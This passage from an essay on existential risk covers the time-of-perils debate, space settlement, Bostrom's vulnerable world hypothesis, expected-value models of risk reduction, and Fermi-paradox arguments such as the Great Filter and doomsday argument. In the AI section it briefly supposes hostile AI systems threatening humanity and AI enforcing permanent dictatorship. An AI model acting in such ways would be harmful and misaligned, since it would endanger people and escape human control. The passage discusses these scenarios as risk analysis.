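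Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several objections. One is that consumption drives the risk in the 2020 version, whereas the dangers that most worry pessimists come from technology. The newer version largely answers this by making the hazard rise with technology. His doubt about safety research is harder to answer, because research that protects against a danger can also create it. Nobody can yet deflect a large asteroid, for example, but anyone who learned to push one away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If protection against some danger always created as much risk as it removed, β would not be greater than α for that danger, and the model's good result would no longer hold.

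Thorstad also points out that no planner is in charge. Governments leave safety to each other and think about the next election. In a lecture, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh likewise argues that markets and governments will probably underinvest in preventing extinction, since most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations (Australian Treasury, 2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result. In one of their examples, protection improves on a fixed timetable however fast technology advances. Slow technological growth then keeps the total hazard finite, but faster growth makes it infinite and catastrophe inevitable.

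The history of pollution supports both sides. Sulphur dioxide mostly harmed the voters who paid to reduce it, whereas carbon dioxide harms the whole world, and global emissions have not yet clearly begun to fall. Existential risk is more like carbon dioxide because it also threatens the whole world. Greater wealth will probably make people more willing to pay for safety, but they also need governments that can act on this willingness together.

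The model mainly concerns *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear weapons ready to fire. Leaving that condition sooner reduces the total risk. Technology can also carry *transition risk*, which comes from developing something new. Faster progress doesn't change the total transition risk if each invention carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, but it increases the total if inventions are harder to control when several arrive together. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero, but that doesn't show that the risk will fall.

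### Settlements beyond Earth

Sagan thought every civilisation that survives must eventually settle other worlds. Suppose humanity has five self-sufficient settlements, each with a 1 in 6 chance of dying out in a century. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same century is 1 in 7,776, and survivors could resettle the empty ones. But if there is also a 1 in 100 chance per century of a disaster that destroys all of them, adding more settlements can't bring the total risk below 1 in 100.

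Thorstad thinks the worst dangers would reach every planet people settle. Distance protects best against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts the natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. People who could kill everyone on Earth with a virus could probably get it to Mars as well. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but founding them would take millennia. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have an 84% chance of being gone within the first thousand years.

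Rendall replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that great distances would make war between worlds difficult and give them less to fight about, much as the Amazon may have helped keep peace in South America. Some settlers would leave to get away from the rest of humanity and might refuse all contact, which would protect them from hostile software or dangerous ideas. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Readers pointed out that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so an attacker able to destroy the Earth might well reach an isolated colony too. A colony would also need advanced technology to keep its people breathing, so a collapse that farmers on Earth could live through might kill everyone there.

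The American political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, arguing that expansion into space would itself threaten humanity. He compares a settled solar system to the islands of Polynesia armed with hydrogen bombs. Bowen, a scholar of space policy, writes in a review that Deudney also expects dictatorships, because space habitats would have to strictly control their inhabitants. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, which disputes his argument, reports that he wants humanity to wait at least several centuries before expanding.

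Rendall and Deudney could both be right, but about different periods. Early settlements would be fragile and within range of each other's weapons, while a civilisation spread over many stars would be very hard to destroy. Space settlement could therefore raise the risk before eventually lowering it, and it would probably come too late to make the time of perils short.

### Detection, treaties and artificial intelligence

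The 2022 EA Forum essay *The discount rate is not zero* argues that the risk will not fall, because old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous tools get easier to obtain. It estimates that humanity can expect to survive another 8,200 years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.2% per century. In a comment reproduced in the forum's *Time of perils* entry, the researcher Carl Shulman disagreed and gave seven reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries.

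Four of them are about making society harder to destroy. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop pathogens. Countries outside a nuclear war would be able to survive a nuclear winter. Small local factories would replace supply chains broken by a disaster. Shulman's fifth reason is space settlement. The last two depend on AI. Systems that share humanity's goals could block hostile ones, and AI police could enforce a treaty against wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

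The first four are more convincing than a general hope for wisdom, because people have already begun to develop some of the technology, such as genetic monitoring of sewage and foods that grow without much sunlight. A country can also use them to protect itself without waiting for the rest of the world. But most of them address known dangers, and Shulman relies heavily on AI for lasting safety from whatever people invent later. He thinks the risk could settle at around 1 in a million per century, which would give humanity a 99% chance of lasting a million years.

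One reader replied that hostile AI alone might pose a 1 to 5% risk per century even in a world with friendly AI. Shulman answered that a new hostile AI would be vastly outnumbered by trustworthy systems already in place. That answer holds only if the first very powerful systems are trustworthy, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason to worry that they won't be. In its model, once the market is large enough, companies race to build AI with general abilities even though they should expect success to leave them worse off. Going slower could raise or lower the risk. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a slower pace leaves more time for safety research but also exposes people to each dangerous stage for longer. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous those stages are and how productive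 the research is.

Ord rates AI as the largest danger of this century, at 1 in 10. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that much of this may be transition risk, which would not return once humanity had survived the arrival of superhuman machines. But even without the AI risk, Ord's other estimates would leave a total risk of about 7% per century, down from about 17%. Surviving AI would end the time of perils only if AI then protected people from the other dangers, or if those dangers fell for other reasons. Machines that could enforce a treaty for billions of years could also keep a dictatorship in power for as long. Civilisation would then survive, but as a permanent dystopia, which counts as an existential catastrophe.

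### The urn of inventions

The strongest reason to expect that the danger won't fall is that people will keep inventing things. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

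Bostrom illustrates the danger by supposing that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his scenario, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Explaining to his colleagues why they should stop their research would spread the secret, but few of them would listen without an explanation. A government could close every physics department, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Once cities started to explode, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and search homes constantly. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version, since society might instead fall apart.

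Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive each use has to be to devastate such a world.

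Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade. A vulnerable world could therefore suffer a disaster that killed more than a billion people without losing its technological civilisation. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. If that version is true, lasting safety is impossible under present institutions.

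Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks civilisation could survive even if it is true, because a protective technology might arrive or governments might gain enough power to prevent misuse. To guard against biological weapons, for example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories didn't need their own machines. Protection against every possible black ball would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, perhaps before the dangerous invention appeared, which would create a risk of permanent tyranny.

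Even if some possible invention would end civilisation, we can infer little from that about how soon people will make it. Suppose that one in 200 major inventions would end civilisation, and that people make ten major inventions per century. The risk would be about 5% per century for as long as that rate continued. It would fall if protective inventions usually came first, or if people eventually ran out of important things to discover. Having survived past inventions is only limited reassurance, because most of them gave individuals far less power than future ones might.

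### What a high risk does to the case for prevention

People often assume that the greater the risk to humanity, the more someone can do for the distant future by reducing it. Thorstad uses a simple model, which he credits to Ord, to show that this is wrong unless the danger is temporary. Suppose that each century humanity survives has a value v, the risk of extinction is always r per century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is

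v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r.

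Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth lowers it to 18%. That adds 2 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. Cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth adds only 0.01 points, but the future is worth 1,000v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, a proportional cut removes more of it but the future is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly. If people instead lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, their work is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

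More generous assumptions don't help the pessimist much, because preventing one disaster does little for the distant future if another is likely to destroy civilisation soon afterwards. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. In the original model, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only about 0.56v.

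This result changes if humanity is in a time of perils, a dangerous period after which the risk falls permanently. The table shows the results of Thorstad's model for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during that period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Gain if the later risk is 1 in 100 per century | Gain if it is 1 in 1,000 | Gain if it is 1 in 10,000 |
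|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 1 in 70,000 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that if the risk is high now, a long future is possible only if the danger is temporary. The dispute is about how likely that is. The EA Forum essay reaches a conclusion similar to Thorstad's. Shulman objected that this conclusion depends on near certainty that humanity will never reach a safe and stable condition, and the same objection applies to Thorstad. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a personal estimate of 5 or 10% for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to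 1 in 10,000, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% permanently. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, roughly 160 times its value in the simple model. With Shulman's later risk of 1 in a million, it would be worth about 1,600v.

The possibility of a time of perils adds less than the simple model's 0.1v only for someone who gives a two-century dangerous period with a later risk of 1 in 10,000 a probability below about 1 in 1,600. Assigning such a low probability takes a great deal of confidence about technology and governments centuries from now. The objections to the idea that wisdom, wealth or space settlement will lower the risk justify doubting that the danger will pass by itself, but they don't justify that much confidence.

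Thorstad's argument concerns only the value of reaching a vast future. If a disaster threatened to kill everyone alive today, lowering its probability from 20% to 18% would save about 160 million lives on average, even if humanity had no long future. He accepts that some efforts to prevent catastrophe may be worth their cost for the sake of people already alive.

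## What the absence of other civilisations can show

All the evidence about how long civilisation will last comes from Earth, which has had only one worldwide technological civilisation. If astronomers could observe a thousand others, they could count how many had lasted a million years, but they have not found any other civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" People now call the conflict between the huge number of stars and the lack of visible civilisations the *Fermi paradox*. One proposed answer is that civilisations destroy themselves.

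### The Drake equation and its last term

In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars to listen for signals. A year later he wrote an equation to organise a meeting on the subject at Green Bank, West Virginia. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, gives it as

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect now. R* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of those stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three terms are the fractions of habitable planets that develop life, of planets with life that develop intelligence, and of intelligent species that send out signals. L is the average number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable. Some writers use L for a civilisation's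 whole lifetime, which could be much longer because a society might stop broadcasting but survive.

The product of the terms before L is the rate at which detectable civilisations appear. Carl Sagan estimated this rate at one every ten years in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963). If each lasted 1,000 years, the galaxy would contain about 100 at any time. Sagan thought a civilisation would either destroy itself within a century of becoming able to communicate or learn to live with its weapons and last more than 100 million years. He saw a "sober possibility" that L for Earth would be measured in decades.

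Sagan assumed that at least a few per cent of civilisations avoid disaster. From this he settled on an average lifetime of ten million years, and so on a million civilisations. The average could be that long even if nearly all of them failed. If 95 in 100 died within a century and the other five lasted 200 million years, the average would still be about ten million.

Drake wrote his equation a year before the Cuban missile crisis. In an interview with Cooper (2025), *The Cold War's Impact on SETI*, the historian Rebecca Charbonneau argues that astronomers' discussions of L reflected their fear of nuclear war. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner was among the most pessimistic. He suggested in an interview with Gearhart, *von Hoerner on SETI*, that civilisations might either blow themselves up or stagnate, with few in between, though he expected an exception or two among a billion cases.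 These astronomers had no data on L and were applying their judgement of the Cold War to other planets.

### The Great Filter

The American economist Robin Hanson treated the lack of visible aliens as a warning about humanity's future. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argues that life on Earth has spread into every place it could live, so some descendants of a spacefaring species would settle other stars even if most preferred to stay home. They would probably visibly change the places they settled, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

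Hanson lists nine steps from a suitable star system to the settlement of space. They include the first self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth step. Since nobody seems to have completed the ninth, at least one step must be extremely unlikely. The *Great Filter* is whatever step or steps stop almost all lifeless matter from becoming a long-lived, spacefaring civilisation.

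If the hard step is behind us, the absence of visible civilisations is no reason to worry. Suppose only one star in a billion trillion ever produces a society like ours. The visible universe has about that many stars, so we should expect to be alone. But if one star in a million did so, there would be about a thousand trillion such societies, and we see none that has expanded. Humanity's chance of expanding would then be tiny. Hanson thinks finding life elsewhere would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

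Hanson looks for hard steps in Earth's past by comparing evolution to picking locks. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks in order, and they would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail, but when you succeed, the last two locks take about 0.24 hours each on average, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Hard steps therefore tend to be evenly spaced in the history of any planet that completes them. Hanson finds gaps of roughly 0.5, 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 billion years between major changes in life on Earth, which is consistent with several hard steps in the past. But because steps of very different difficulty end up evenly spaced, we can't infer from the spacing how hard they were, or whether they are enough to explain the lack of aliens. Some of the changes also coincided with events such as the rise of oxygen.

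To be the Great Filter, self-destruction would have to happen to civilisations almost without exception. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) points out that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still fill the galaxy. Sotos's model of biotechnology can produce a high enough rate, but only by assuming that the danger stays constant for tens of thousands of years. Nick Bostrom, as summarised in Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008), notes that temporary collapses like Rome's would not be enough either.

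If the filter lies ahead, knowing about it would offer little comfort. Carl Shulman argues that other civilisations would presumably have noticed the danger too, so any precaution we think of has probably failed many times before. But a filter ahead need not kill anyone, since a species that lived happily on one planet for a billion years would fail Hanson's ninth step just as one that died in a nuclear war would.

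### An upper limit of 5,000 years

In February 2026, two physicists in Tehran used the absence of aliens to put a number on L. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, start from a shortened Drake equation:

N = n × f × L / T

Here n is the number of habitable planets in the galaxy, f the fraction that produce a technological civilisation, and T the time for which a planet can support life. They make five assumptions:

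- The galaxy has about a million Earth-like habitable planets.
- Every one of them produces a technological civilisation, so f is 1.
- Each planet does this only once.
- Each planet can support life for 5 billion years.
- On average, no more than one civilisation exists at a time.

With a million civilisations spread over 5 billion years, one appears every 5,000 years on average. If they lasted longer than that, more than one would usually exist at the same time, so their lifetime, L, can be at most 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper limit, not a prediction.

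The limit depends almost entirely on the first two assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible. The table shows how the limit changes.

| Fraction of habitable planets that produce technology | Limit on L with 100,000 planets | With 1 million | With 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 years | 5,000 years | 500 years |
| 1 in 100 | 5 million years | 500,000 years | 50,000 years |
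| 1 in 10,000 | 500 million years | 50 million years | 5 million years |
| 1 in a million | no limit | no limit | 500 million years |

Rahvar and Rouhani justify setting f at 1 by noting that life appeared quickly on Earth and that evolution tends to produce more complex organisms. This is weak support, because intelligent beings could only find themselves on a planet where life had started early enough for them to evolve, so Earth's early start may be an observation selection effect. Hanson also notes that advanced tool use has evolved only once on Earth. Gertz cites telescope data suggesting around 300 million Earth-like planets in the galaxy. If all of them produced technology, L could be at most 17 years, yet human industry has already lasted more than ten times as long. It is much more plausible that most such planets never produce a civilisation.

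The assumption that only one civilisation exists at a time goes beyond what astronomers have observed. Rahvar and Rouhani accept that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap without detecting each other. Even if we knew that no others existed now, the upper limit on L would be higher than 5,000 years. If the average number of other civilisations were one, there would still be a 37% chance that none existed at a given moment. That chance falls to 5% only when the average reaches three, which corresponds to an L of 15,000 years.

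They also mistakenly claim that signals from any civilisation that broadcast during the past 100,000 years should be reaching us now. If a planet 1,000 light years away sent a signal 50,000 years ago, the signal passed Earth 49,000 years ago. We can receive a signal from that planet now only if it was broadcasting 1,000 years ago. Signals may also be too faint to detect. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that others could detect humanity's ordinary radio emissions from up to about 60 light years away, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across.

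### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

Sandberg and colleagues think the Fermi paradox comes from treating guesses as known values. In a simple example, they multiply nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 10^43. But if they draw the nine values at random from the range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

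"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then applies the same method to the Drake equation. The largest uncertainty is how often life begins, since nobody knows how the first self-copying system formed. The paper's estimates of that rate span hundreds of orders of magnitude. The mean number of civilisations per galaxy is 27 million, but a small share of very optimistic cases produces that figure. The median is 0.32. Before taking into account any evidence from searches of the sky, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 52%. Combining published guesses for each term at random instead gives a 30% chance that we are alone.

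The table shows how different observations change their estimates.

| What astronomers have not found | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Median fraction of habitable planets with life | Median L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any observation) | 52% | 64% | 1 million years |
| Signals from 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 9% | 860,000 years |
| Any civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 3 in a million | 450,000 years |
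| Galaxy-wide civilisations in 100,000 other galaxies | 66% | 4 in 10^19 | 900,000 years |
| Any sign that settlers have reached our region | 99.6% | 3 in 10^38 | 1 million years |

Sandberg and colleagues began by assuming that L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, was equally likely to fall within any power of ten between 100 years and 10 billion. Their median of a million years comes from that assumption, not from evidence about civilisations. Taking into account that we have observed no aliens greatly reduces their estimate of how common life is, but at most roughly halves the median L. They conclude that the lack of aliens is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

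A simpler calculation shows why Hanson's warning depends on biology. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that practically every civilisation destroys itself before spreading, and that the only other possible explanation for the empty sky is that civilisations hardly ever arise. If you gave that second explanation a 1% chance beforehand, the empty sky should raise your estimate of self-destruction from 10% to 92%. If you gave it a 50% chance, your estimate should rise to 18%. Sandberg and colleagues make a good case that 50% is closer to the truth than 1%. They accept that their conclusion would fail if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars or a moon of Saturn could therefore revive the warning.

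Astronomers could test L more directly by looking for civilisations that have died. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, calculate that the flash from a war using all of Earth's nuclear weapons would be far too faint to see from another star. Fallout might make the upper atmosphere glow green for several years, which future telescopes could perhaps detect, but astronomers would have to be looking during those years. If each of Rahvar and Rouhani's million planets had one such war in 5 billion years, and the glow lasted ten years, the chance that even one was glowing now would be about 1 in 500.

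### Civilisations that stop growing

Long-lasting civilisations might also be common but hard to see. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue that no civilisation can keep growing exponentially, because it eventually uses resources faster than they are replaced. Some would collapse, while others would slow down and survive without having spread across the galaxy. On this view, the failure to observe other civilisations rules out only long-lasting ones that expand quickly.

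*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) replies that a civilisation could live sustainably at home and still send out a colony ship. If each colony did the same, they would fill the galaxy without any one of them growing quickly. Sustainable living could therefore explain the absence of aliens only if every long-lived civilisation declined forever to send such ships. This objection is strong if the galaxy has many civilisations, but much weaker if it has only a handful.

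Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, suggest why growth might have to stop. Studies of cities find that wages, patents, crime and energy use grow faster than population, roughly as population to the power 1.2. A society that kept growing this way would need infinite resources within a finite time unless a major innovation reset the process, and each reset would have to come sooner than the last. By their formula, a population ten times larger has about 37% less time between crises. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a globally connected civilisation behaves like one enormous city, and must eventually either fail to innovate in time and collapse or deliberately give up growth. L would then have two typical values, one short and one long. They cite the recovery of the ozone layer and the cuts in nuclear arsenals as small examples of societies changing course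 in time.

They acknowledge that the theory has no evidence yet. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern among cities need not hold for a whole civilisation, which can learn from its members' mistakes. The pattern varies even among cities, since crime in Indian cities grows more slowly than population. Slowing world population growth is also a problem for the theory, because the rate has more than halved since the 1960s without a global collapse or any collective decision to stop growing.

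Still, some imagined futures for Earth show how a civilisation could last yet be hard to detect. *Strategies for Observing Technosignatures on Terrestrial Exoplanets* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025) examines the same ten futures that Blanco and colleagues used to model collapse and recovery. In two of them, distant astronomers would find no sign of technology without extremely advanced instruments, such as a probe sent to the planet. Civilisations that collapse and recover would also be undetectable for part of the time.

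### The doomsday argument

The *doomsday argument* is an attempt to estimate how long humanity will last using our position in human history, without evidence about other civilisations. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in the early 1980s, the philosopher John Leslie developed it, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

Gott assumes that we are not observing humanity at a special moment, so the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in its total lifespan. There is then a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that lifespan. If only 2.5% of it has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5% has passed, the future will be one thirty-ninth as long. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott's range for its remaining time is

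200,000 / 39 ≈ 5,100 years to 200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years

The same rule gives an industrial society 250 years old between about 6 and 9,750 more years.

Carter and Leslie count people instead of years. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that you give the smaller total only a 1% chance. Roughly 117 billion people have been born so far, so you are among the first 200 billion. If you regard yourself as a random member of the whole human race, this was certain if the total is 200 billion, but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is 200 trillion. Your early position therefore raises the probability of the smaller total from 1% to 91%.

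One objection is that the answer depends on what we count. Applying Gott's factor of 39 to births gives an upper limit of about 4.6 trillion more people. At today's rate of around 130 million births a year, they would all be born within about 35,000 years, far short of the 7.8 million he gets by counting years. The argument gives no basis for choosing between births and years, or for deciding whether to include earlier human species or descendants very different from us.

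Gott's rule also ignores everything else we know. It would give a healthy one-day-old baby a 95% chance of living between 37 minutes and 39 more days. The physicist Carlton Caves made a similar point in 2000, noting that the rule gives a 14-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28. Defenders can limit the rule to cases where we know nothing about typical lifespans, but that would exclude humanity, because we know something about its likely lifespan from fossils, weapons and the frequency of eruptions. Hanson gives the doomsday argument less weight than the Great Filter because the strength of the doomsday argument depends on what one assumes about other evidence.

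When we know only how long something has lasted, Gott's rule adds little to the estimates from past survival. It implies that something that has lasted t years has a t/(t + m) chance of lasting another m years. By this rule, after 81 years without a nuclear attack, the chance of another century without one is 81/181, or about 45%, the same as Laplace's rule gives.

The deepest objection concerns treating yourself as a random human. The Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks argued in 1992 that you should also count your own existence as evidence. If 200 trillion people will live instead of 200 billion, there are 1,000 times as many chances for you to be one of them. This favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1 and cancels the effect of your early position, leaving the chance of the smaller total at 1%. Bostrom has pointed out that Dieks's reasoning also has a strange consequence. If two theories of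 the universe were otherwise equally good, and one implied a trillion times as many observers, you should be almost certain of that one without any experiment. Philosophers have not agreed on which of these assumptions to give up.
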